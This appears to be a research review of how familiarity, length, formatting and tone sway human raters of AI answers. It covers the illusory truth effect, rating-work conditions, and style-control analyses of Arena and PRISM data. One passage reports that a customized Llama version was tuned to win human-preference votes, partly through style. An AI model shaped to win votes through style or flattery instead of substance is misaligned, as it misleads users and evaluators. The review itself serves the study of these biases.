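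Both meta-analyses call for caution because they fill in missing statistics. Henderson and colleagues had planned a meta-analysis but gave up because so many papers left out the necessary statistics. They criticize Dechêne and colleagues for filling in missing standard deviations for 23 studies, 45% of the total. Ye and colleagues also had to fill in standard deviations for 136 of their 366 effect sizes, and correlations for 282. When they repeated the calculation with low and high values for the missing numbers, the estimates ranged from 0.35 to 0.44, so the average does not depend heavily on the missing data.

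Results vary widely between studies, even though the confidence interval is narrow. The table gives some of the averages that Ye and colleagues report for different kinds of study.

| What varied between studies | Condition | Effect of repetition (g) |
|---|---|---|
| Task when first meeting the statements | Judging whether they are true | 0.10 |
| | An unrelated task | 0.42 |
| | Only reading or listening | 0.47 |
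| Signs of truth or falsehood at first meeting | Signs that the statement is false | −0.18 |
| | None | 0.43 |
| | Signs that the statement is true | 0.70 |
| Material | Trivia and similar statements | 0.41 |
| | News headlines | 0.17 |

People who considered whether a statement was true when they first saw it believed it only slightly more when they saw it again. When people had a sign that a statement was false, such as an unreliable source or later feedback, repetition on average made it less believable than a new statement. The smaller effect for headlines may arise because researchers did not always choose ambiguous ones, or because the format makes readers more cautious. The effect tended to be larger when people initially saw each statement for more than five seconds, but this result depended on how the researchers filled in missing data.

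Together, the study features that Ye and colleagues examined explain only about 37% of the variation between studies. General warnings that some statements might be false made no detectable difference, and neither did the time allowed for the final judgment or whether the statements were actually true.

Familiarity's effect on belief probably fades with time. Henderson tested delays of a few minutes, a day, a week and a month within one experiment and found that the effect shrank as the delay grew. Ye and colleagues found no steady decline across studies with different delays, but those studies also differed in other ways, so Henderson's comparison is better evidence on this question.

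### Does knowledge protect people?

Fazio, Brashier and colleagues (2015), in *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth*, found that repetition increased belief even in statements that contradicted what participants knew. They identified known facts from general norms and by checking what each participant knew after the experiment. The finding challenged researchers' long-held assumption that repetition sways people only when they don't know the answer.

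When researchers check participants' knowledge after an experiment, the experiment itself may have changed the answers. Fazio (2020), in *Repetition increases Perceived Truth even for Known Falsehoods*, therefore measured knowledge beforehand and still found the effect. *The Role of Motivation and Prior Knowledge in the Illusory Truth Effect* also reports it for people who had relevant knowledge.

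The dispute is about why knowledge fails. People might search their memory and go by ease only if they find nothing, or ease might lead them to answer "true" before they search at all. Fazio and colleagues compared mathematical models of these two possibilities. Let K be the probability that someone retrieves the relevant fact, F the probability that ease leads them to answer "true", and G the probability that they guess "true" when they have nothing else to go on. For a false statement, the models give these probabilities of answering "true":

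Knowledge first: (1 − K) × [F + (1 − F) × G]

Fluency first: F + (1 − F) × (1 − K) × G

Suppose a person has a 90% chance of retrieving the fact and guesses "true" half the time when neither knowledge nor fluency decides the answer. Suppose also that repetition raises F, the chance of relying on fluency, from 0.1 to 0.3. If the person uses knowledge first, the chance of accepting the falsehood rises only from 5.5% to 6.5%. If the person uses fluency first, it rises from 14.5% to 33.5%. The models therefore differ most for statements that people firmly know to be false.

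In the 2015 study, the fluency-first model fitted the data better. Shechter and Klauer (2025), in *Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect*, argue that the comparison was unfair because the knowledge-first model assumed that people retrieve what they know as easily for false statements as for true ones. A true statement closely resembles the fact in memory, but a false one, such as "Helicopter is an airplane without an engine", requires the reader to recall a different fact and notice the conflict. When they allowed for this difference, the two models fitted seven existing data sets about equally well. They also point out that some falsehoods in the 2015 study counted as known when only 60% of people in an earlier sample had answered correctly.

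Their first new experiment, with 198 online participants, included falsehoods that almost anyone would reject. Repetition increased belief by 0.37 standard deviations for true statements, 0.25 for plausible falsehoods and 0.17 for implausible ones. The knowledge-first model fitted these results well, but the fluency-first model did not.

The second experiment is less decisive. Before each statement, 126 students in Freiburg saw either a helpful fact, such as "Helicopters require fuel while gliders do not", or an irrelevant one. The helpful facts made the students much more accurate but did not significantly change the effect of repetition. The knowledge-first model fit the results better than its rival but still deviated from them significantly (p = 0.001). Repetition also increased belief in true statements more than in false ones, the opposite of what both models predict.

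Shechter and Klauer argue convincingly that earlier data could not settle which process comes first. They do not show that knowledge makes people immune to repetition, since even the implausible falsehoods seemed slightly truer when repeated (p = 0.02). Knowledge seems to reduce the effect substantially when a statement is plainly absurd, and less when someone has only learned the right answer at some point.

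### Repetition and the quality of arguments

Unlike arguments, trivia statements give readers little to examine because they contain no reasons. Repeating weak arguments had made them more persuasive in one earlier experiment and less persuasive in another. Moons and colleagues suspected that the effect of repetition depends on how closely people read.

Thirty-nine women at the University of California, Santa Barbara, read arguments for a comprehensive exam like the one in Petty and colleagues' study. Half learned that their own university was considering the exam, and the others that a distant university was. Each student read either weak or strong arguments, then used a seven-point scale to rate her agreement with those arguments and with new ones of the same quality.

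Students whom the exam would not affect agreed more with repeated arguments (4.57 on average) than with new ones (3.78), and the gain was similar for weak and strong arguments. Among students whom it would affect, repetition raised agreement with strong arguments from 4.32 to 5.17 but did not significantly change agreement with weak ones (3.34 and 3.20). A second experiment with 52 students produced a similar pattern, although the contrast between weak and strong arguments among the affected students fell just short of significance (p = 0.07).

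Moons and colleagues also used the second experiment to separate the influence of content from that of familiarity. They assumed that people accept a strong argument either because they have examined it or, failing that, because it feels familiar, but accept a weak one only through familiarity:

P(agree with strong argument) = C + F × (1 − C)

P(agree with weak argument) = F × (1 − C)

In these equations, C is the influence of examining the content and F is the influence of familiarity. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives C, and dividing the second by (1 − C) then gives F. Personal relevance raised C from 0.16 to 0.32, and repetition raised F from 0.56 to 0.67. Relevance did not significantly change F, so careful readers seem to have been as influenced by familiarity as anyone else, but they also had their own view of the arguments, which could counter it.

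The result is plausible, but these small experiments do not establish it firmly. In the first experiment, the gap between strong and weak arguments was no larger among the affected students (1.47 points) than among the others (1.67), so it is doubtful that relevance made them read more closely. The equations also don't quite match the ratings. If repetition changes only F, it should increase agreement with weak and strong arguments by the same amount, but among the affected students only the strong arguments gained significantly.

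Research on plain statements suggests why careful reading would help with weak arguments in particular. Garcia-Marques, Silva and Mello varied how motivated people were to judge accurately and whether they had to remember a string of letters while judging. On a seven-point scale, repetition raised truth ratings by about 1.1 points among motivated, undistracted people and about 1.4 points among unmotivated, distracted people. Effort reduced the effect only slightly, presumably because thinking harder about an unfamiliar fact does not reveal whether it is true. A weak argument, however, contains a flaw that a careful reader can find. Careful reading should therefore counteract familiarity mainly when the text or the reader's own knowledge provides grounds for rejecting a claim.

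### Is it reasonable to trust familiar statements?

Believing a statement more after hearing it repeated can be sensible, even though the name "illusory truth effect" implies a mistake. Suppose a source answers a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time and makes its errors at random. Someone who starts with no idea of the answer should be 80% confident after one report from the source. If the source considers the question afresh and gives the same answer, their confidence should rise to 94%, because the source is unlikely to make the same error twice. If the source is right only 30% of the time, repetition should make the statement less believable, lowering confidence from 30% after the first report to about 16% after the second.

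*The Not So Illusory Truth Effect* develops a formal model along these lines and tests it in a preregistered online experiment with 4,947 participants. Repetition had a substantially smaller effect when most statements were false than when most were true. In the mostly false condition, a majority of participants showed no illusory truth effect, and some believed statements less after repetition. This is hard to explain if repetition always increases belief automatically.

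Other evidence suggests that people do not adapt so readily. Ye and colleagues' meta-analysis found no relationship between the share of true statements and the size of the effect. However, participants may often have had no way to tell how many statements were false, which would make this a weak test of the theory. Bell (2025) found that people did not adjust their truth judgments to how much advertising they saw, although advertising is a familiar case of sellers repeating their claims. People can apparently learn to distrust familiar statements in some unreliable settings, but they don't always do so.

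The rational argument holds only when repetition adds evidence. In the example, the second report adds evidence because the source considered the question again. The reader would have learned nothing new from a copy of the first answer. The typical experiment is closer to copying, since the researcher shows the same sentence twice. Trusting familiar statements can therefore serve people well in general and still mislead them in the laboratory.

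The same reasoning applies to prose that is easy to read. Clear prose may be a fair sign that a human author understands the subject, but it is a poorer sign with a language model, which can write smoothly about subjects it gets wrong.

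## Which features of AI answers should raters over-reward, according to this research?

Persuasion research predicts that raters will rely on superficial cues most when they have little reason to examine an answer or little ability to judge its content. Rating jobs differ widely in both. For example, one rater may have five minutes to judge a long answer on an unfamiliar subject, while another may be a specialist with 20 minutes for a single comparison.

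### Does rating work encourage careful reading?

In the exam experiment, argument quality mattered more to students who might have to take the exam themselves. A contractor who rates an answer about blood pressure medication won't be taking the drug, so a mistake in the answer won't directly harm them. Their stake is in earning money and keeping the job. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* describes a UK worker who earned $15 an hour for judging answers on correctness, conciseness and suitability. *Data Annotation Specialist*, a job advertisement from the AI company Cohere, offers 30 Canadian dollars an hour for 16 hours a week of work that includes comparing answers and explaining the choices.

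Users who vote on answers to their own questions have more reason to care which one is right. But many asked because they didn't know, so they may be unable to check an answer even if they want to.

*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* reports a 2025 survey of 160 US data workers by the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity. Median pay was $15 an hour. About 69% of respondents had to meet average times for their tasks, and more than half of those said the times were often too short to do the work accurately. A former worker for the platform Outlier recalled having five minutes to read an essay-length task, grade it and write feedback. Some workers said they earned nothing for time beyond the limit. The survey reached people through social media and worker networks, so workers with complaints may have been more likely to respond. It also covered jobs other than rating AI answers.

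Five minutes can be too little for a careful comparison. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025), annotators compared two long answers to a difficult question about a document. Just choosing between the answers took about seven minutes on average (419 seconds), and the annotators still agreed only moderately (Fleiss' κ = 0.47). *Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation* (2025) reports a much shorter time, about 45 seconds per comparison. It also reports that judgment quality fell over a session, but only five people made these comparisons, so this is weak evidence of fatigue.

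Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) point out in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that available datasets usually lack records of raters' workload, breaks and time on task, so researchers generally can't tell which preferences came from tired raters.

Raters differ in how much they know as well as in how much time they have. Only 13% of workers surveyed by AWU-CWA and TechEquity said they had received adequate training for every task. Google used to encourage its raters to pass specialized AI answers to someone with the right expertise. In late 2024, according to the same report, it began encouraging them to rate the parts they understood. Raters can judge an answer's layout and tone even when they can't follow its chemistry.

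Other projects recruit raters for their knowledge. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes an NVIDIA dataset with ratings from more than 6,400 people. Raters of science answers needed a relevant degree, and raters of code needed experience as software engineers. The project encouraged raters to check facts with a search engine but banned AI tools, whereas *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) let its annotators use both. The experts in *JudgmentBench* had a median of 10 years' experience and could take up to 20 minutes per evaluation, though the recorded times average a little under five minutes.

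People may put less effort into a task they share. *Cognitive effort in additive task groups* reports two experiments, with 23 and 41 people, on judging job descriptions. People who believed others shared responsibility for the judgments used simpler strategies in one experiment and less of the available information in the other. In HelpSteer3, three to five people independently rated each pair of answers, but it is unclear how much raters think about colleagues they never meet.

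Wang and colleagues then kept the three ratings that agreed most. This filter removes careless outliers but can also remove careful ones. If three raters favor an answer for its length and two reject it because they found an error, the filter discards the two ratings based on the error. High agreement among the remaining ratings therefore doesn't show that raters judged content, because raters who use the same cue also agree.

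Audits give raters a reason to be accurate, at least on whatever the auditor checks. One worker in the union survey described weekly quality-control tasks, but 86% of respondents found the standards for staying in the job somewhat or very unclear. Some projects check less. *Decoding Alignment* (2025) notes that Anthropic did not filter workers for an early dataset by agreement or other direct measures of label quality. Feedback can also be slow. In *A Longitudinal Study on Different Annotator Feedback Loops in Complex RAG Tasks* (2025), feedback went in batches to an intermediary, who decided how to pass it on to the external annotators.

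Rating work also has features that should encourage careful reading. Raters know their job is to find the better answer, while the students in the razor experiment were only looking through a booklet of advertisements. Under HelpSteer3's guidelines, raters score correctness and clarity separately, tick boxes for problems such as incorrect information, and justify their preference in writing. Seeing two answers side by side also helps, because if they contradict each other, at least one is wrong and the rater knows which claim to check. But it also makes differences in length and layout obvious.

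Raters who score each quality of an answer separately may still not judge each one independently. In *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework*, Elangovan, Liu and colleagues (2024) warn of a halo effect, in which an overall impression influences ratings of individual qualities. A rater who finds an answer pleasant to read may therefore give it a higher score for accuracy. This could affect research as well as training, since 9 of the 19 papers they sampled from leading medical journals used rating scales to judge whether AI answers were correct and complete.

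One experiment suggests that raters' reasons can be shallow. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 50 paid raters choose between pairs of AI answers and explain some of their choices. On four of each rater's 20 trials, the explanation page secretly showed the rejected answer as their choice. In 91% of these cases, raters did not object in their explanations. One rater had chosen an answer that traced the name "morning star" to the planet Venus, but then praised the rejected answer, which said that Lucifer was a planet, as "specific and accurate".

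The result means that a fluent justification is poor evidence of a careful choice. It does not prove that these raters skimmed, because some noticed a swap without mentioning it at the time, and people in earlier research missed swapped photographs of faces almost as often.

### What should each cue do?

Lau, Low and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use*, apply Chaiken's heuristic-systematic model to AI answers. They treat fluent language and an authoritative tone as cues that lead people to accept an answer without examining it. The same reasoning yields predictions about other features. Each row below assumes two equally accurate and informative answers that differ in the cue. The classic experiments did not vary formatting, tone or citations, so the rows on those features extend the theories.

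| Cue | Mechanism | Expected direction | When the effect should grow or shrink | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length and number of points | Raters assume that more text or more reasons make a stronger case | Favors the longer answer | Grows with less time or knowledge; shrinks or reverses when careful readers notice weak points | Padding sways careful raters as much as hurried ones |
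| Lists and headings | Text is easier to scan, and the number of points is visible | Favors the formatted answer | Grows when raters skim long answers; shrinks for short answers | Formatting makes answers easier to read but does not raise their ratings |
| Confident tone | Raters assume that people who sound sure know the subject | Favors the confident answer | Grows when raters can't check a claim; shrinks when they know the facts | Unjustified confidence sways experts as much as novices |
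| Technical wording | It suggests expertise but is harder to read | Uncertain, because the mechanisms conflict | Both effects shrink when raters know the subject | Wording changes perceived expertise and reading ease but not ratings |
| Citations | Raters assume that claims with sources are reliable | Favors the answer with citations, even irrelevant ones | Grows when sources are slow to check; shrinks when raters open them | Irrelevant citations have no effect on raters who don't open them |
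| Agreement and praise | People trust those they like, and existing opinions guide their thinking | Favors the agreeable answer | Grows when raters judge replies to their own messages; extra effort may not help | Contractors reading a stranger's conversation respond as strongly as the user |
| Familiar or repeated claims | Ease of processing feels like a sign of truth | Favors the familiar claim | Grows for plausible claims that raters can't check; shrinks when they judge truth at first reading | Repetition makes no difference even to raters who lack relevant knowledge |

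Agreement differs from the other cues because caring about the topic may strengthen its influence. Someone who told a model that a diet cured their migraines may read a skeptical reply closely to find fault with it. A contractor rating the same conversation has no such belief to defend, and any praise in the answer is for someone else. The theory therefore predicts that users will reward agreement more than contractors do, even though users have more reason to want a correct answer.

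The theories conflict most clearly over technical wording. Suppose one answer warns that a drug "reduces glomerular filtration" and another that it "makes the kidneys filter less blood". Most people will find the plain version easier to read, so research on processing fluency predicts they will believe it more and think better of its author. But the technical version sounds like a doctor, and a rater who assumes experts are usually right should prefer it.

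Neither theory establishes which effect is stronger. The two effects could cancel out, leaving raters with no average preference even though wording influenced many of them. A kidney specialist should be less susceptible to both effects, because a specialist can read either version easily and judge the claim without relying on how expert it sounds. Together, the theories predict that wording will influence nonspecialists more than specialists, but not which version nonspecialists will prefer.

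To explain why raters preferred one version, researchers would have to measure how easy each version was to read and how expert it seemed. Otherwise they could credit perceived expertise if raters preferred the technical version and ease of reading if they didn't. Under HelpSteer3's guidelines, raters score the complexity of an answer's language separately from its helpfulness. But the complex answers in such a dataset may also contain different information, and only a counterfactual pair, with the same content worded two ways, would hold the information constant.

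### Where could repetition enter?

A single answer might state a claim in its opening sentence, explain it and then repeat it in a summary, where it may seem truer. Raters who judged the claim when they first read it should be less susceptible, since Ye and colleagues found that such judgments nearly eliminate the effect. Guidelines can also penalize repetition, as HelpSteer3's do by including a checkbox for it and lowering the clarity score of repetitive answers.

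Repeating a claim also makes an answer longer, so a fair test of repetition needs a comparison answer of the same length without it. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) tested a related change by lengthening answers with copied text and having LLMs judge them. The longer answers won significantly more often when the judge was a small Llama 3 model than when it was a larger one. The theory would predict the same pattern for weaker human judges, but a small language model may favor length for different reasons.

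The same false claim can also appear in both answers of a pair, and the rater may find it more believable the second time they read it. This need not change which answer they choose, because the claim could raise both answers' scores equally. The larger risk is that the rater misses the error and doesn't report that both answers are wrong.

HelpSteer3 always paired answers from two different models. When both answers make the same claim, their agreement can be evidence for it, whereas two answers from one model may repeat the same mistake.

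Finally, raters who see many answers from one model may favor it over a new one because they get used to its phrasing and find it easier to read, though they may also get bored with it. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) describes how this exposure can occur in PRISM, a dataset of ratings by people conversing with language models. A participant first rates answers from up to four models and chooses one to continue with. Each later turn brings two answers from the chosen model. In a five-turn conversation that starts with four models, the participant rates 12 answers, nine of them from the chosen model.

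PRISM and HelpSteer3 recorded ordinary ratings without varying repetition, so they can't isolate any of these effects. Elangovan and colleagues warn evaluators that repeated or familiar information can seem truer, but they cite psychology experiments and don't report testing this on people rating AI answers.

### Why a preference for long answers is not enough

Raters who choose the longer answer may be choosing it because it is better. Poor quality can also weaken the preference for longer answers. Raters in *PARIKSHA* (2024), a multilingual evaluation, leaned slightly toward longer answers, but less so when the difference exceeded 100 words. The researchers suspected that some of the very long answers contained gibberish. Answers with citations may also be better in other ways, so *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) controls for differences in content.

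When raters have a fixed time limit, a longer answer also leaves them less time to check each claim. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (2026), people judged whether AI answers of different lengths were correct. The longer answers necessarily took more time and effort to read, so the study could not separate the influence of length from that of reading effort.

The persuasion theories predict that raters give more weight to cues such as length, relative to quality, when they are less motivated or less able to evaluate an answer. A preference for padded answers over concise ones of equal quality isn't enough to show this, because raters may like longer answers however closely they read.

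An invented example shows the difference. Suppose that raters choose according to the Bradley–Terry formula, with each answer's score given by its utility to the rater:

utility = a × quality + b × length

Quality runs from 0 to 10, and length is in hundreds of words. The weights a and b describe the rater. Answer A scores 7 for quality and is 100 words long, while answer B scores 6 and is 300 words long. The quality score already counts any useful information in the extra 200 words, so an ideal rater would give length no weight.

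For a careful rater, a = 1.2 and b = 0.1, so Answer A's advantage is 1.2 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 1.0, which gives a 73% chance of choosing A. For a hurried rater, a = 0.4 and b = 0.4, so A's advantage is 0.4 × 1 − 0.4 × 2 = −0.4, and the chance falls to 40%.

The table adds an inattentive rater, whose choices are more random but who does not rely more on length relative to quality.

| Rater (invented) | a | b | Chooses the better, shorter answer A | Chooses an answer 200 words longer when quality is equal | Quality points that 100 extra words can offset (b/a) |
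|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 1.2 | 0.1 | 73% | 55% | 0.08 |
| Hurried | 0.4 | 0.4 | 40% | 69% | 1.00 |
| Inattentive | 0.3 | 0.025 | 56% | 51% | 0.08 |

All three raters choose the longer answer more than half the time when quality is equal. The hurried and inattentive raters both choose A less often than the careful rater does, so lower accuracy does not confirm the theory either. Only the hurried rater lets 100 extra words make up for a full point of quality.

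In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs of answers twice, three days apart, and preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons. If they had an equally clear favorite in every pair and chose independently each time, they would have picked the favorite 80% of the time, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. The remaining choices could come from raters who lapsed at random or from raters who relied more on cues on one of the days, and the inconsistency alone doesn't show which.

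The distinction matters for training because random errors tend to average out across raters, whereas a shared reliance on length does not. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk express this by letting an answer's score depend on the rater's state, s:

P(A preferred to B in state s) = σ(r(A | s) − r(B | s))

A reward model then fits the average of these probabilities across all the states in the data. If half the choices between A and B come from the careful rater and half from the hurried one, A wins about 57% of the time. The reward model would then score A about 0.27 points above B, instead of the 1.0 that the careful rater's choices alone would give. Collecting more ratings in the same proportions would make the 0.27 estimate more precise but wouldn't move it closer to 1.0. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present no data from raters and focus mainly on distress rather than haste, but the arithmetic applies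 to both.

To test the prediction, researchers could randomly assign raters more or less time, vary length and quality independently, and estimate a and b for each group. They would need a measure of quality that doesn't come from the raters, such as whether an answer contains a planted error. They would also need many judgments, because the interaction between need for cognition and argument quality was small or absent in large replications. If b/a were no higher in the hurried group, the persuasion theories would not explain the preference for length, however strong that preference was.

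## Do raters reward longer and more heavily formatted answers?

On average, raters prefer longer answers, in PRISM, a dataset of ratings from people conversing with language models, and in votes on Arena. They also favor lists, headings and tables, but less strongly, and they disagree much more about formatting than about length. Longer answers often contain more useful information, so it is harder to establish how much of the preference for length is a mistake.

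### Ratings of answers to the same prompt

PRISM participants rated each answer to their opening prompt from 1 to 100. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, reanalyzed these ratings, which cover 1,396 participants, 29,347 answers and 21 models. They measured twelve features of each answer's text and fitted this regression:

rating = αc + Σ βk xk + μm + πp + ε

αc is a constant for each conversation, so the regression compares only ratings that one person gave to answers to the same prompt, and a generous rater or an easy question can't distort it. The terms μm and πp adjust for the average appeal of each model and each position on the screen. Each xk is a feature of the answer, and βk is the difference in rating points associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in that feature when the other features stay the same. Length enters as the logarithm of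 the word count, so going from 50 words to 100 counts as much as going from 100 to 200.

Of the twelve features that Chen and colleagues measured, length had the largest coefficient. An increase of one standard deviation in length added 5.56 points, about a tenth of the typical 52-point gap between a participant's highest and lowest ratings in a conversation. Similarity in meaning to the prompt came next (3.69). Lists, headings and bold lines added 1.93 points, while phrases in which the model refused or described itself as an AI lowered ratings by 2.14. Adding all twelve features raised the share of variation that the regression explained from 19.5% to 25.6%, so most of the variation in ratings remained unexplained.

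Later in each conversation, participants rated two answers from the same model. They still tended to score longer answers higher, but the coefficient for length fell to 1.84 points. Other coefficients shrank too. Similarity to the prompt fell from 3.69 to 1.12, and the penalty for refusals fell from 2.14 to 0.81. Two answers from one model tend to be alike, which gives raters less reason to score them differently, so the smaller length coefficient doesn't establish that two-thirds of the original effect came from differences between models.

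After the conversation ended, participants also rated the answer they had chosen on several qualities. They tended to rate it as more "factual and informative" the longer it was relative to the alternatives (a standardized association of 0.09). The number of figures and names per 100 words had almost no association with this rating (0.01). Participants may have taken length as a sign of accuracy. But their ratings weren't necessarily wrong, because the question combined two qualities and a longer answer can be more informative without being more factual.

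The weight on length rose by 1.38 points for each standard deviation increase in prompt length, and was 1.68 points higher in conversations about controversial topics than in ones where participants could discuss anything. Raters may have good reasons for both patterns. A long prompt often contains several requests, and a short answer about abortion or immigration may leave out one side.

These ratings date from late 2023, and the median answer had just 57 words. A cap on length also cut off 12.9% of the answers in the middle of a sentence, although the regression includes a separate measure of such defects. At 57 words, many readers would reasonably want more. In their written comments, at least 24% of participants asked for longer or more detailed answers at some point, and at least 7% asked for shorter ones. (The rules that Chen and colleagues used to detect these requests missed most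 of them, so the true shares are probably higher.)

People who asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ones. This suggests that the preference for length is partly a taste that raters know about and can describe, since a rule of thumb they applied without noticing would be less likely to match their requests.

### Style control on Arena

Arena's voters see longer and more elaborate answers than PRISM's participants did. In 2024 the site's operators began to estimate how much of a model's success there came from length and formatting, using an adjustment called style control. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes the method, which adds terms for style to the Bradley–Terry formula:

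P(A preferred to B) = σ(βA − βB + Σ γk zk)

Here βA and βB are the strengths of the two models, zk is the difference between the two answers in style feature k, and γk is the effect of that difference on votes. The four features are length in tokens (words or pieces of words) and the numbers of headers, bold elements and lists. For each one, the difference is relative to the total:

zk = (featureA − featureB) / (featureA + featureB), then normalized

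The ratio of the length difference to the combined length is 0.02 for answers of 500 and 520 tokens but 0.33 for answers of 20 and 40 tokens, although the difference is 20 tokens in both cases. Normalizing puts the four features on a common scale so that their coefficients can be compared. The table shows the coefficients for regressions with different sets of features.

| Features in the regression | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
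|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length and formatting | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

When two models are equally strong, an answer with one extra unit of length has a 56% chance of winning, while an answer with one extra unit of lists has a 51% chance. Lists appear more than three times as influential if the regression leaves out length, because answers with lists tend to be long. Estimates of formatting's appeal are therefore too high unless they control for length.

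An invented example shows how the adjustment can reverse a ranking. Suppose model A beats model B in 55% of votes, a lead of 0.20 on the Bradley–Terry scale. If A's answers are always one unit longer and otherwise similar in style, length adds 0.25 to A's lead. The adjusted lead is −0.05, so the formula predicts that A would win 49% of votes if its answers were as short as B's.

After the adjustment for length and formatting, Grok-2-mini fell from 6th place to 18th and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 6th to 4th. The leader, a version of GPT-4o, stayed first. Many models were close together (five shared 6th place), so even a small adjustment could move a model several places. Claude 3 Opus rose to 14th when the adjustment covered only length, but to 8th when it covered only formatting.

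In April 2025, LMArena refitted the model with extra terms for emoji and emotional tone (*Does Sentiment Matter Too?*). Length still had the largest coefficient (0.238). A very positive tone helped a little (0.029), a negative one hurt a little (−0.043), and emoji made almost no difference on average (−0.004). Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick dropped in the adjusted ranking. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that this version of Llama was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Llama's drop would be expected if the customization worked partly through style, but the adjustment alone can't establish that.

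Arena still uses style control. Its *FAQ* mentions this as one reason for choosing the Bradley–Terry formula, which is easy to extend with more terms. However, the *Leaderboard Changelog* reports that in August 2025 Arena made the unadjusted formula the default for models that search the web, because style seemed to affect those votes differently and the operators wanted to study how.

In May 2026 they used the same technique against two other biases. Arena had begun to interrupt some ordinary chats and ask users to choose between answers from two randomly selected models. These users favored the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier replies. Familiarity would predict the second bias, but people may also stay with a company because they liked its earlier answers, or prefer a reply that matches the rest of the conversation.

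Style control estimates what would happen if style differences disappeared and everything else stayed the same, but in real votes quality can change along with style. LMSYS gives the example of a model that explains its reasoning step by step, which can make an answer both longer and better. The adjustment then attributes to length votes that the model earned through quality. The adjusted ranking is therefore not a pure measure of substance, and Grok-2-mini may have deserved some of the votes that the adjustment took away.

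### How much accuracy is length worth?

Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026), in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, analyzed length and accuracy together in one statistical model of Arena votes. They used 128,317 votes on English prompts from mid-2024 and from April to July 2025. An LLM judge scored each answer's accuracy from 0 to 10, under instructions to ignore style, length and helpfulness. The researchers estimated how much accuracy and thirteen style features contributed to an answer's appeal, and how much these contributions differed between users. They also included a term for each of the 105 language models.

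The table gives their estimates for a user with average tastes. The two answers in each row differ only in the way described.

| First answer compared with second | Chance that the user picks the first |
|---|---|
| Accuracy score of 10 instead of 7 | 57% |
| Accuracy score of 7 instead of 3 | 73% |
| One standard deviation longer | 60% |
| Contains a table | 54% |

The shortest tenth of the answers had 81 tokens or fewer and the longest tenth had about 1,700 or more, so one standard deviation on the logarithmic scale is roughly a tripling of length. Tripling the length predicted a slightly larger gain in popularity than raising the accuracy score from 7 to perfect. By the same estimates, an answer with an accuracy score of 6 would be about as popular as one with a perfect score and a third of the length. The judge's instructions reserved scores of 6 and 7 for answers with a minor error or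 an unsupported claim.

Length made up for serious errors less easily. The loss from an accuracy score of 3 was more than three times the gain from one standard deviation of extra length, and users almost never chose an answer with a score of 0. Fradkin and colleagues conclude that judged accuracy has the largest effect on votes, with most of that effect at the bottom of the scale.

These estimates depend on the LLM judge's accuracy grades. When a second judge graded a sample of the answers, the two agreed in 81% of cases on whether accuracy was low, middling or high, but they often disagreed about the middling ones. Random errors in measuring something usually make it look less important than it is. Users may therefore care more about moderate errors than the table suggests, in which case extra length would make up for less inaccuracy.

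Users differ widely in the styles they like. About 46% dislike emoji and 42% prefer answers without tables, even though the average user slightly favors both. Emoji may have had almost no effect in Arena's own regression because these opposing tastes cancel out in an average. Lists, headers and bold type also had average effects close to zero after controlling for length.

Tastes for length are less divided. Fradkin and colleagues estimate that only 9% of users prefer shorter answers, and the PRISM ratings imply a similar figure. Chen and colleagues put the average weight on length in those ratings at 0.23 on a standardized scale, with a standard deviation between participants of 0.17. If the weights follow a bell curve, about 9% of participants would have a weight below zero, meaning they prefer shorter answers. The agreement is encouraging because the two groups and the answers they rated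 were so different, but both estimates are uncertain. Fradkin and colleagues could rarely link votes to the same person, so some of the variation they found between users may come from one user wanting different things on different occasions.

### Are longer answers simply better?

Raters could prefer longer answers because they notice that those answers are better, without relying on length. The studies above rule out some versions of this explanation, including the possibility that better models write more. The PRISM regression and the study by Fradkin and colleagues both control for each model's average appeal, and PRISM participants preferred longer answers even when comparing two from the same model.

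Another version is that longer answers are more accurate. This can't fully explain the Arena votes, because length mattered a good deal even between answers with the same accuracy score. The judge probably missed some real differences in accuracy, but they would have to be large and closely related to length to produce a 60% win rate on their own.

The remaining explanation is that longer answers are more complete. An answer with three correct ways to remove a stain and an answer with only one can both score 10 for accuracy, but most people would find the first more useful. PRISM's regression also misses this difference, because it includes the number of figures and names per 100 words, and a longer answer with the same density contains more of them in total. None of these analyses holds usefulness constant, so they can't separate a preference for more content from a preference for more words.

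In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji had crowdworkers, experts and language models compare answers with deliberate flaws. Answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short. This is worrying if readers will rely on the answers. But an answer that is too short is missing content, so this result doesn't separate the effect of length from the effect of content either.

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers et al., 2025) provides the best evidence that people are mistaken to reward length. It asked people how likely a model's answers to multiple-choice and short-answer questions were to be correct. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers, but no more accurate in judging which ones were right. Completeness doesn't justify the added confidence, since people were asked only whether the answer was correct. However,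 participants judged one answer at a time, and a rater comparing two answers might be less impressed by length if the other answer exposed an error.

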